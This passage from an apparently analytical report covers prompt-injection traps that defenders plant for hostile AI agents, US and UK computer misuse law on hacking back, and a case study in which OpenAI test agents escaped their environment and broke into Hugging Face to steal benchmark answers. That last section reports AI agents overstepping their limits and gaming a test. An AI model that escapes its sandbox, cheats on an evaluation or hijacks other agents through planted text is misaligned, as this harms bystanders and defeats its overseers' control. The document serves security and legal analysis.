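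The 2024 success rate very probably does not apply to agents running on the best current models, or to any agent whose operator isolates it properly. It may still be roughly right for careless operators using cheaper models, and the recent ARTEX attacks show that many people attack with middling models. The active mode would therefore tend to work against less capable attackers and fail against those a defender has most reason to fear.

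### The same method against authorised testers

Penetration testers use the same kinds of agent with their clients' permission, and planted text affects those agents too. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) showed this on CAI, the agent framework whose keys AgentTrap later obtained. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and Rynning had found the weakness and reported it to the developers.

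In their scenario, a tester points the agent at a suspicious server whose web page contains a hidden instruction. The agent mistakes the instruction for evidence of a flaw and tries to exploit the supposed flaw, which would give whoever runs the server control of the tester's machine. This took less than 20 seconds. CAI had wrapped the page in markers with an instruction to treat it as data, but the researchers say the model took the markers as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

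The researchers tried each of 14 variants ten times. Many of the variants disguised the command by encoding it. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded. The paper also gives a figure of 100%, which means that every variant worked at least once. Success rates ranged from 70% for instructions hidden in code comments to 100% for the most direct instructions.

The researchers then added four protections: an isolated environment for running commands, a filter on replies from the target, a block on writing suspicious scripts, and further checks on what enters and leaves the model. None of the 140 repeat attempts succeeded. The researchers already knew those attacks when they designed the protections, so the result is weak evidence that the protections would stop new ones, and they describe the defence as fragile. CAI's later failures against AgentTrap support that description, although Wang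 and colleagues assumed an agent running without isolation, so they probably did not test the full set of protections.

The 91% from this study and the 95% from Mantis come from different set-ups, so their closeness proves little. The more important finding is that the method cannot tell a criminal's agent from a tester's. Both agents look for weak services, try the easy ones first and run commands on a machine that someone chose for them. Mantis treats a break-in to a decoy as proof of bad intent, but clients pay testers to break in. If a company forgot to tell its testers about the decoys, Mantis could take over a tester's machine that holds confidential reports on other clients' security flaws.

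### A trap or a counterattack?

Until the last step of the active mode, the defender only replies to requests from the outside machine. The agent connects to the decoy, breaks in and reads the reply. Its model writes the planted command, its harness runs it, and its machine opens a connection to the defender. Every harmful step up to this point happens on the operator's side, carried out by the operator's own software.

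Mantis then runs its test command on the other machine. Because the defender is running a command on someone else's computer, the active mode that Pasquini and colleagues built ends in an ordinary intrusion, though by an unusual method. The case is harder to judge when the planted command does the damage itself, for example by erasing the disk, and the defender never accesses the other machine.

There is a reasonable case for calling this a trap. The text harms nobody who stays out of the decoy. The operator chose to send out a program that acts on what it reads, and gave it a computer to act on. The harm also falls on the machine that ran the command, whereas a defender who attacks an address found in a log may hit a relay that only passed the traffic along. Banks put dye packs among their banknotes, and few people would say that a bank has attacked a robber when one goes off.

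A planted command differs from a dye pack, which marks the money and the robber, because it can do whatever its author likes. The defender writes the command, intends its effect and hides it from anyone who might have stopped it. Mantis delivers it only after detecting an attack, so it is aimed at a particular intruder. A burglar who steals a poisoned bottle decides to drink from it, but nobody on the operator's side decides to run the planted command. The agent's role in the harm is closer to a hijacked tool's than to that of a person who takes a foolish risk.

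The study of CAI weakens the trap argument. When a criminal's web page causes a tester's agent to give the criminal access to the tester's computer, security researchers call it an attack on the tester, even though the criminal only answered a request. Defenders therefore can't justify doing the same thing by pointing out that the text was on their own machine. They need another justification, and the obvious one is that the agent was breaking in, while the criminal's victim was not.

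That justification depends on how strong the evidence of a break-in is. SQL injection on a login page is strong evidence, since hardly anyone does it by accident. An anonymous login to a file server is much weaker evidence, because some file servers accept anonymous visitors on purpose, and a researcher, an indexing program or a curious employee might log in for harmless reasons. Yet the file server was the more effective decoy, because it is so easy to get into. The hidden hint that a service is vulnerable weakens the evidence further, because the defender has then encouraged the behaviour that is supposed to prove bad intent.

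Where the defender acted and where the harm fell may also matter to a court, depending on how computer misuse statutes define access and authorisation. To decide whether the active mode is reasonable, it is better to compare it with other forms of hacking back, because it shares their main danger of harming a machine the defender knows almost nothing about.

### What the defender cannot see

Wang and colleagues state the limits plainly when they set out what their defender can do. The defender observes the agent's requests and controls the replies, but has no access to its prompts, its internal state or the environment it runs in. Several things that bear on whether sabotage is justified therefore stay hidden when the planted text takes effect:

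- Who owns the machine. It may belong to the operator, a cloud company's customer or an earlier victim.
- What else runs on it. It may be a disposable machine or one that other people depend on.
- How much power the agent has there. The same command may reach one empty folder or every file on a shared system.
- Whether anyone gave permission. The agent may belong to a tester working under contract, or to one who typed the wrong address.
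- Which machine will run the command. An agent that has already broken into one server may work from there against the next, so the planted command could run on the defender's own server.

A defender can also learn which model and harness an agent uses. *Say Shibboleth*, by a team including Pasquini and Ateniese, describes decoy services that make an agent reveal information about itself to get what it wants. One withholds credentials until the agent names its model and writes short documents, whose style helps identify the model if the name is missing or invalid. Another leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records how the harness reacts. The researchers identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the correct harness out of four 92% of the time.

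Agents whose operators told them to lie gave a false name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the method that trusted declared names then fell from 95% to 8%, while writing style alone still identified the model in 77% of runs. Knowing the model could help a defender choose planted text that is likely to work and link one attack to another. It does not reveal who owns the machine, since a criminal, a tester and a criminal using a stolen server can all run the same model in the same harness.

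These decoys work without running anything on the attacker's machine, which the researchers present as an advantage. They write that Mantis's active mode and similar tools "can be considered a form of hack-back" and are therefore not generally applicable. The 2024 paper had already acknowledged that hacking back raises ethical and legal problems, and offered the tarpit as the more general option. A defender who uses only the tarpit gives up the chance to seize the attacker's machine, but avoids the risk of breaking into a stranger's computer by mistake.

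## What American and British computer misuse law permits

Suppose a company that sells appointment software to clinics finds a hostile agent in its cloud account. The agent is using a junior employee's login and reading stored passwords. It connects from a server at a foreign hosting firm, and the company doesn't know who controls the server. The company can lawfully cancel the login and isolate the affected machines immediately. It then considers the five kinds of sabotage, from misleading the agent to attacking the operator's model.

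American law very probably lets the company mislead or halt the agent inside the company's own account, but it forbids breaking into the server or attacking the operator's systems. No court has ruled on the intermediate response, planting a command that harms the machine the agent runs on, though most of the arguments go against the company. British law leads to similar answers but protects the milder traps less explicitly.

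### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Its two most relevant offences concern access and transmission. A person commits the access offence by intentionally entering a computer without authorisation, or exceeding their authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. The transmission offence does not require entry. It consists of knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. The U.S. Code defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. A person also commits an offence if they intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss, even if they did not intend the damage.

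The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, including one outside the United States, so in practice it protects nearly every machine on the internet. It makes no exception for machines that criminals use or for victims who strike back. It does exempt lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which is one reason companies that want to strike back seek government backing. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so a trap that never goes off may still be a crime.

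A first transmission offence usually carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the act causes at least $5,000 of losses within a year, affects a patient's medical care, threatens public safety or damages ten or more computers. An offender who knowingly or recklessly causes a death can be sentenced to life.

Congress never defined "authorization". The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that a person who misuses access they already have does not exceed it. Khanna, in the student article *Ignore Prior Instructions*, explains the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a system or part of it. Raghavan and Engelking, both former federal prosecutors,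 and Tang doubt in *Cyber Offense* (2026) that the ruling helps anyone who gets into an attacker's system without permission. Its logic may even count against such a defender, because if a bad purpose does not make permitted access a crime, a good one is unlikely to excuse unpermitted access.

### The permission to run defensive measures

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) expressly permits a private company to run a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent, even if other laws would forbid it (U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*). Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), the term covers any technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat, except one that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially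 harms" a system whose owner has not consented.

A fake password in the company's own account fits that definition, and a context bomb probably does too. The active mode of Mantis does not, because it gives the defender access to someone else's machine. The word "substantially" seems to allow slight effects on systems the defender doesn't own, such as the computing time an operator wastes in a tarpit. Ownership is less clear for a company that rents its computing, because the cloud provider owns the hardware. The company can reasonably treat its own account as its system, but would be wise to check the provider's terms before planting anything that might affect other customers.

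The 2015 Act also protects companies from lawsuits over authorised monitoring, which courts must promptly dismiss under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*. Congress did not grant the same immunity for running defensive measures, so a company whose decoy injures someone could cite the Act's permission to use such measures but would still have to argue the case.

The 2015 Act is in force on 5 December 2026 but may soon lapse. It first expired on 30 September 2025. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a spending law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 renewed it for a year, backdated to that expiry. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap now keeps it in force until 11 December. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension,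 but the Senate version does not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) attributes the obstacle to Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long extension tied to limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that he says would protect free speech.

A lapse of the 2015 Act would not make decoys illegal. The Act adds a permission and expressly leaves "otherwise lawful activity" alone, so without it the company would rely, as defenders did before 2015, on the ordinary argument that it may do as it likes in its own account. The company would lose the Act's protection against other laws, which matters most for responses whose legality under the CFAA is doubtful. Breaking into the server is illegal whether or not Congress renews the Act.

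### Misleading or halting the agent inside the account

Misleading the agent carries little legal risk, because the company only fills its own account with fake passwords and false reports. It enters nobody else's computer and damages nothing. The operator pays for some wasted computing, but that expense is not "damage" under the CFAA. Raghavan and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that actions within an organisation's own network are generally permissible. Steptoe's *Taking the Offense to Defend Networks Another Perspective*, an older essay on a law firm's site, likewise calls honeypots on one's own network "perfectly legal".

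Recording what the agent does raises a separate issue under the federal Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to intercept other people's electronic communications. Someone who takes part in a communication may generally record it, and the company takes part when the agent sends commands to its decoy. Raghavan and colleagues accept that defenders may capture what an attacker sends to a honeypot.

The risk grows when a decoy keeps working after it leaves the account. Suppose the agent copies a fake customer list that reports back whenever someone opens it. Raghavan and colleagues warn that such a file might violate the CFAA once it reports from the attacker's device, and that a tool recording keystrokes or screenshots there might also violate wiretap laws. According to the Steptoe essay, a company could probably use a beacon legally, depending on how it works. Both are commentators' readings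 of the law. The cautious option is a fake password that does nothing by itself and alerts the company only when someone tries it on the company's own systems.

A context bomb is harder to classify because its purpose is to stop a program. A prosecutor who read the transmission offence literally could argue that the company knowingly sent the agent information, in the form of text, and intended it to stop the run, which made the program unavailable. The definition of damage does not require the effect to last.

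The company can argue that it did no damage, because the harness still works and the operator can start another session within seconds. It can add that the provider's own filters often stop the session. A company is also free to close a connection or return an error, which may also end an agent's run. If that is not damage, it is hard to see why a paragraph that triggers a refusal should be. While the 2015 Act remains in force, the company can also argue that halting a session inside its own account is a defensive measure that does no substantial harm to the operator's system.

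Those answers are probably enough, but no court has tested them. A hostile operator is unlikely to sue, since that would mean admitting the break-in. A complaint is more likely to come from an invited contractor whose agent opened the fake secret, because that agent had permission to be there and its owner would have no reason to hide. A single lost session would rarely cost close to the $5,000 that a civil claim under the CFAA normally requires, so the dispute would more likely be about the contract.

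### A planted command that does damage elsewhere

If the company uses the active mode of Mantis, it runs commands on somebody else's machine and has no plausible defence under the CFAA's wording or the 2015 Act. The law is unsettled on a planted command that does the damage by itself, such as one that erases the disk.

It would be a weak defense for the company to say that it transmitted nothing because the agent broke in and chose to read the text. The CFAA covers anyone who "causes" a transmission, even if someone else requested it. Criminals infect computers in the same way, through web pages that visitors' browsers request. Courts have also interpreted "transmission" broadly. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), a federal appeals court held that loading an erasure program onto a laptop could count as a transmission, whether the program arrived over the internet or on a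 disk.

Khanna thinks it is unclear whether ordinary language hidden in a document is a "program, information, code, or command". But "information" is a broad term, and a planted instruction to erase a disk usually contains an actual command. Khanna's doubt about causation is better founded, because the agent's own decision comes between the text and the harm. Still, a defender who had tested the text until agents obeyed it could hardly claim that the harm was unexpected.

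*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, similarly expects courts to treat an agent as its operator's tool when the operator deliberately uses it to break in, so the agent's autonomy would not break the chain of intent. The same reasoning fits a defender who deliberately takes control of someone else's agent. The advisory also describes a new California law that stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping civil liability solely because it acted autonomously. It is debatable whether a defender who hijacks an attacker's agent has "used" it.

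The company's best remaining argument is that the operator, by telling the harness to run whatever the model wrote, in a sense authorised the command in advance. Khanna identifies a related gap in the access offence. Someone who plants text never bypasses an access restriction, because the agent reads the text with permission and then acts with its own valid access. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has exceeded their access, and Khanna wants Congress to close the gap.

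Relying on this gap has two difficulties. First, the transmission offence does not depend on access, so the gap largely does not affect it. Second, the operator gave the agent permission to run commands that served the operator's own goal, which did not include wiping the operator's disk. Courts treat SQL injection similarly, and Khanna cites the law professor Orin Kerr's view that it is unauthorised because it runs contrary to a web page's intended function. A prompt injection that makes an agent attack its owner seems no different. If the machine belongs to an earlier victim, the operator had no right to authorise anything on it.

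A criminal who planted text for a tester's agent to read, as in the study of CAI, could make all the same arguments. A judge could still distinguish the cases by the defender's purpose, but the CFAA does not, so the judge would have to rely on a doctrine such as self-defence.

Few courts have dealt with prompt injection. Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes a case in which OpenEvidence, a medical information service, accused its rival Doximity of using prompts to extract trade secrets. Doximity replied that anyone could have got the same answers by asking. OpenEvidence dropped the trade secret claim and now relies on unauthorised access and business torts, and the case is paused for mediation. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers about $16,500 for hiding white text in a petition to mislead the court's AI system. The system caught the text, but the court held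 that the lawyers breached their duties by inserting it, whether it worked or not. Because the ruling rests on lawyers' duties to the court, an American defender can learn little from it about computer crime.

Some defences only trick the agent into revealing secrets, as AgentTrap does with API keys. Bush and Gray think existing legal authority favours treating this as trade secret misappropriation, though no court has decided the point. A criminal will not sue over a leaked prompt, but a leaked key may belong to someone whose account the operator stole. A company that logs in with that key accesses the provider's computers without authorisation, so it should send the key to the provider instead.

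*On Hacking Back* (Schneier, 2025) quotes John Carlin, a former Justice Department attorney, who places tactics between pure defence and intrusion in a legal grey area and advises companies to use them only with government oversight or authorisation. A command that erases a stranger's disk may be more clearly illegal.

### Entering the server, and the Baker–Kerr debate

Breaking into the server to shut the agent down is the clearest violation of the five. The company enters intentionally, obtains information by looking around, and impairs a program by stopping it. Raghavan and colleagues call criminal exposure "near certain" unless the government has authorised the operation. The Federalist Society's *Cybersecurity and "Hacking Back"* reports that the Justice Department also considers hacking back illegal and that some notable experts disagree.

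Stewart Baker, a former official of the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, argued in 2012 that a victim may sometimes follow stolen data into the thief's network. Kerr, a former computer crime prosecutor, defended the traditional view that doing so is a crime. *The Hackback Debate*, by Baker, Kerr and Volokh, collects the exchange. Baker and Kerr both accept that the result depends on the meaning of "authorization".

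According to Baker, in *The Legality of Counterhacking*, Kerr holds that the CFAA protects computers rather than data. The owner of the computer, not the owner of the data, therefore decides who may enter, and a visitor has full permission or none. On that view, a company whose customer list is on a thief's disk has no more right to access the disk than a burglary victim has to break into the burglar's flat.

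Baker argues that the CFAA can protect both computers and the data on them, and that more than one person can have rights in the same data. A company would therefore keep some right to a stolen customer list wherever the thief stored it, and that right might authorise the company to retrieve it.

Baker's reading has some support in the text, because Congress defined exceeding authorised access in terms of the information a person is entitled to obtain. It also avoids the odd result that a thief's permission matters more than the victim's. But Kerr's reading gives people a rule they can follow. If owning data gave someone the right to enter the computer holding it, anyone whose photograph or record was stored on another person's computer could claim a right to break in and retrieve it.

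Later cases lean towards Kerr. The gates test in *Van Buren* sounds much like a rule of full permission or none, although the Court was considering an insider and said nothing about victims of theft. Alston & Bird describe *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which customers had given Perplexity's AI browser their own Amazon logins and Amazon then told Perplexity to stop. A court found that Amazon was likely to show that continued access was unauthorised, even though the customers had agreed to it. The finding suggests that the owner of a computer can override people with a real interest in the data on it, but it is preliminary, and the appeals court has suspended the resulting injunction while it considers the case.

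Baker's argument would not help the company much in any case. It might support retrieving the stolen customer list, or perhaps deleting it. But the agent, its harness and the operator's passwords are not the company's data, so a right to recover stolen records would not allow the company to switch the agent off. Baker reports in *Hackback Debates*, written after a further discussion with Kerr, that the two found a surprising amount of common ground, especially on policy.

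A company that only looks, without breaking in, can reasonably argue that anyone may read files an attacker has left on an open web page. Bush and Gray note that defendants can cite *Van Buren* and *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a case about collecting data from public web pages, in support. Raghavan and colleagues take a stricter view of reconnaissance and warn that probing networks without authority could violate the CFAA.

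A company does not remove its legal risk by having its own AI agent respond to an attack. Raghavan and colleagues describe a defensive agent that finds a compromised machine, treats it as another system to test, and follows the attacker onto a third party's computers. Alston & Bird suggest that if an operator gave an agent vague instructions, a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable or whether the operator deliberately avoided learning what the agent would do. A company that tells a capable agent to "stop the attack" without asking how could have difficulty defending itself on either point.

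Attacking the operator's model, data or computing facility breaks the same rules, usually on more machines. A company could instead leave corrupted data in the account for the thief to steal and train a model on. The company doesn't enter anyone else's computer this way, but it intends to impair somebody's software, so it again risks committing the transmission offence. The link between the company's act and the damage is less direct than with a planted command, and a court might find that the thief's decision to use stolen data breaks the chain of causation.

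### What the company would owe a bystander

Suppose the server belongs to a small accounting firm that the operator broke into last month. The company shuts the server down, which stops the agent, but the accountants lose two days' work. Because the company entered the machine on purpose and without permission, it is liable even if it meant well, did not know who owned the server, and did not intend any damage.

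The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and a court order. The victim must normally show losses of at least $5,000 within a year and sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Losses include the costs of investigation, data restoration and interrupted business, so a few days of an expert's time could be enough. If a claim rests only on the $5,000 threshold, the victim can recover only economic damages. That limit does not apply to claims based on other harms, such as an effect on a patient's care.

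The accountants could also bring ordinary tort claims. Raghavan and colleagues add that shutting down one virtual machine may affect the physical computer it runs on, which other customers share, so a single mistake may produce several claimants. The company would face the same liability if it planted a command that erased the accountants' disk, as long as it intended the erasure.

A penetration tester whose laptop the company seized would be in a similar position, although the company might argue that the tester should have isolated the agent. Khanna proposes making organisations that deploy agents responsible for reasonable protection against prompt injection. If courts adopted that duty, a careless tester might recover less, but the accountants would be unaffected because they never ran an agent.

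### Has anyone been prosecuted?

American prosecutors do not appear to have charged any company for hacking back at an attacker. The *New York Times* reported in 2010 that Google had gained access to a computer in Taiwan while tracing an attack on itself, and no charges followed. As of July 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird had found no cases on criminal liability under the CFAA for hacking that AI agents carried out autonomously.

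The absence of prosecutions is weak evidence that the conduct is legally safe. Companies that strike back have good reason to keep quiet, and criminals who lose a server are unlikely to report it. The Steptoe essay notes that a news report about companies retaliating gave no examples, so nobody knows how common retaliation is. Enforcement may also become stricter. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Justice Department to prioritize enforcing existing cybercrime laws against AI-enabled intrusion, and a trap that seizes an outside machine through its AI agent could fit that description.

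### Pleading self-defence or necessity

A company charged under the CFAA might admit the act and argue that it had to defend itself, but the statute contains no such defence, so the company would rely on doctrines that judges developed for other crimes. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who took part in the 2012 exchange, argued that the common-law right to defend property can apply even when a statute does not mention it. Kerr rejected this argument for computer crimes, and no court has accepted it for hacking back.

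A necessity defence is no safer. In a 2001 case about medical marijuana, the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal judges may recognise a necessity defence that Congress did not write into a statute. Courts that allow the defence usually require that the defendant faced imminent harm, had no reasonable lawful alternative and prevented more harm than they caused. The company at two in the morning fails the second condition, because it can cancel the login. It would have a better case if the agent were shutting down clinics' systems from a machine that the company could not isolate and nobody else could reach in time. Even then, it would be asking a court to apply the defence to computer crime for the first time.

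### The same night in Britain

If the company were in London, the main statute would be the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. A victim of theft would struggle to show that they were entitled to control access to the thief's server.

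The British wording avoids much of the American argument about planted text. A company that plants a command to open the operator's machine causes that machine to perform a function, intends to gain access, and knows that nobody has consented. It does not matter whether the text counts as a transmission or whether the machine was already open to access.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or with recklessness about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Causing an act to be done counts as doing it, and temporary impairment is enough. The offence clearly covers sending a command that erases the operator's disk, or breaking into the server and shutting down the agent. Because recklessness is enough, a company that suspects the server belongs to an innocent firm and goes ahead anyway cannot defend itself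 by saying it hoped otherwise.

Section 3 also makes the legality of the context bomb less certain in Britain than in the United States. The company may store text in its own account, but it intends that text to impair a program on someone else's computer. *DPP v Lennon* (2006), decided under an earlier version of the section, concerned a teenager who had sent a former employer millions of emails. The High Court held that a person who accepts email consents to ordinary messages but not to a flood meant to disrupt the system. By analogy, an operator whose agent reads files might accept ordinary files but not ones written to break the agent.

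The analogy is imperfect because the teenager sent the emails uninvited, whereas the agent broke in and took the text. A court would probably be reluctant to hold that an intruder's consent limits what a company may keep on its own systems. But Britain has no equivalent of the 2015 Act's permission for defensive measures, so the company would depend on that argument. A decoy that only misleads the agent raises much less doubt, since the operator's program still works as designed but uses false information.

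Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, if the person intends that damage or is reckless about it. Disrupting health services counts as damage to human welfare, so a company that broke into a server it had reason to think a hospital relied on could commit this offence even if no patient came to harm. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life imprisonment in the gravest cases.

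A person in Britain who attacks a computer abroad can also commit these offences under the 1990 Act. The law of the country where the computer is will usually apply too. The Act does not give victims a right to sue, so the accounting firm would have to bring an ordinary claim, for example in negligence.

British defenders have little more hope of pleading necessity. English courts generally limit the defence to threats of death or serious injury, so the theft of records would not qualify. Someone charged with criminal damage may plead an honest belief that property needed immediate protection, but that offence excludes harm to computer data unless it affects the physical machine. A defender who deletes a file on a server would therefore face charges under the 1990 Act, which has no such defence, although one who smashed the server could raise it.

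Security researchers have campaigned for years for a new defence, because section 1 can criminalise someone who probes a system to find and report a flaw. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. This did not give defendants a new defence. The United States relies on prosecutors' discretion instead. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

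Neither approach would help a company that disables an attacker's server. Researchers look for a flaw so that its owner can fix it, and they are supposed to avoid causing harm. The company would be using the flaw against the owner, so it would need a much wider defence than the one Jarvis described.

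## The Hugging Face intrusion: an attack whose source was unknown

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, would probably have hit an innocent party if it had struck back at the AI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. The agents worked mainly from a stranger's machine. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them and had not meant them to attack anyone, but for a week after Hugging Face removed them, neither company knew whose they were.

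### The break-in and the search for its source

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model, which it never planned to release, could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced refusals and without the filters that normally block such work, to measure their full ability. On 8 July, agents running on these models got out of their test environment and onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and set out to steal them.

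OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers, or processing units, that handle datasets on Hugging Face. In under 13 hours they went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one. Hugging Face counts about 17,600 actions, including the preparations from 9 July onwards, in its timeline *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July.

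Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and told the public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system had run from start to finish. The company did not know which model drove the agents, or whether it was a jailbroken hosted model or a downloaded one.

OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in that description. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name the attack's source. The same day, OpenAI's responders were following up an alert in their research network when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside firm. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two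 of them because of the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Most of this account comes from the two companies involved. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first announcement partly as marketing, because a model that can escape and hack a partner looks impressive. Outside evidence now supports the central facts. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, describes how independent researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that a swarm of about 700 agents had left in public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in its own investigation.

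### Where the agents worked from

The agents used other people's machines and accounts at nearly every step between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Place | Who it belonged to | What the agents did there |
|---|---|---|
| A container (an isolated compartment for running programs) on the cloud service Modal | An unidentified Modal customer | Ran commands with full control and used it as their base |
| An account at a storage firm that OpenAI does not name | A customer of that firm | Stored credentials, data and attack code |
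| 14 Hugging Face accounts | Users whose credentials an agent found online | Gained the ability to publish on the platform |
| Paste, screenshot, link-shortening and request-capture sites | Their various owners | Passed code, commands and results along |
| A public dataset on Hugging Face | Hosted by Hugging Face itself | Sent commands to captured workers and collected their output |

The Modal customer had made a careless mistake but had no part in the attack. Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, told Reuters that the customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code, and that the attack had not compromised Modal itself (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agents took over the container on 9 July and used it as their base for the whole campaign.

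The container was also misleadingly labelled CyberGym, the name of another test of hacking ability, by whoever set it up. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that an unknown third party ran the container and that ExploitGym's maintainers had no role in OpenAI's test. A defender who trusted the label could easily have blamed the academics behind a benchmark.

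The agents stole credentials for Hugging Face's virtual private network, which staff use to reach internal systems, and enrolled the container in it. Inside the network, the container could have passed for one of the company's own devices.

The storage account also belonged to an innocent party. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the agents found the account's credential in a public archive of leaked posts. A script on each captured worker checked the public dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands, and uploaded the results to the same place. To a network monitor, this traffic looked like a Hugging Face machine connecting to Hugging Face.

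### What clues the logs held

Hugging Face's evidence did contain good clues. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an internal OpenAI server and the storage account that the agents had used. The server's name was the more direct clue, but it did not prove that OpenAI was the attacker, because intruders' files often contain their victims' names. The agents had in fact broken into that server. A responder who spotted the name on 13 July would have had as much reason to warn OpenAI as to accuse it.

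The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. The security company HiddenLayer recovered 510 of the agents' files from two public repositories. Its report *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes a tool that searched a whole cluster for terms such as the benchmark's name and the group that publishes its grading service. The datasets and search terms suggested that somebody was cheating on a test, but any laboratory, university or security firm can run such a test.

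Other files were misleading about the agents' motive. The agents had also built tools to list everything in the company's cloud account and to search stored copies of its hard drives. HiddenLayer found nothing in the files that distinguished these tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims. An analyst who inferred the motive from the tools would have suspected espionage or extortion.

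Many of the clues were also hard to read. According to noze, the agents split, compressed and encrypted what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the key. It could not have done this during the break-in, when striking back would have been most tempting.

### What each kind of sabotage would have done

Suppose that Hugging Face had been ready on 12 July to use any of the five kinds of sabotage, from misleading the agents to attacking their operator's facilities. The company has not reported using any of them, and this hypothetical relies on facts that nobody at Hugging Face knew that day.

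Misleading the agents would have been the safest option, and might have helped most. The agents listed every stored secret in one cluster, so they would almost certainly have found a fake one. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals, but nobody combined them in time. A fake secret would have given a much clearer alarm. Fake test answers might also have led some agents to stop, at least until the test rejected the answers. The only loss would have been OpenAI's wasted computing.

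Planted text that makes an agent stop, such as a context bomb, would probably have done little. Such text works best when it sets off an agent's guardrails, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened these. A plain notice that the data was off limits would have been no better, since Swarm traces found that the agents ignored clear signs that the data they were taking was sensitive. Even a passage that worked would have stopped one agent out of hundreds. According to a part of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026), each of the agent's short-lived environments started from scratch, yet the agent rebuilt its tools and carried on.

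If Hugging Face had planted a command to harm the operator's machine, as Mantis does in its active mode, it could have harmed a bystander or itself. The agents ran many of their commands in the Modal container, so a command that opened a connection to the defender would have given Hugging Face control of a stranger's machine. A command to erase the disk would have destroyed the customer's work and the agents' logs, which Hugging Face later used to reconstruct the attack. If an agent had run the command on a captured worker instead, Hugging Face would have damaged its own service. The command would have hit the real operator only if it ran in OpenAI's test environment, where it would also have hit any other research that shared those machines.

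Hugging Face could instead have broken into the container and shut it down. This would have been easy because the service was open to anyone, and it would have interrupted the attack for a time because the agents used the container as their base. But the agents had other relays and switched channels whenever something blocked them, and the customer would have lost a machine for having left it open. Modal could have shut the container down with far less risk of hitting the wrong target. Hugging Face could also close the dataset that carried the commands without touching anyone else's computer.

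Hugging Face could not have attacked the operator's model or computing facilities on 12 July, because it did not know who the operator was. If it had guessed, it might have suspected the benchmark's maintainers or a foreign government. Schneier imagines the same attack coming from a Chinese company's model and thinks it would have been an international crisis. By the time Hugging Face learned that the operator was OpenAI, the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for a week. Attacking OpenAI then would have put its ordinary customers at risk when there was no longer an intrusion to stop.

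### How Hugging Face stopped the attack

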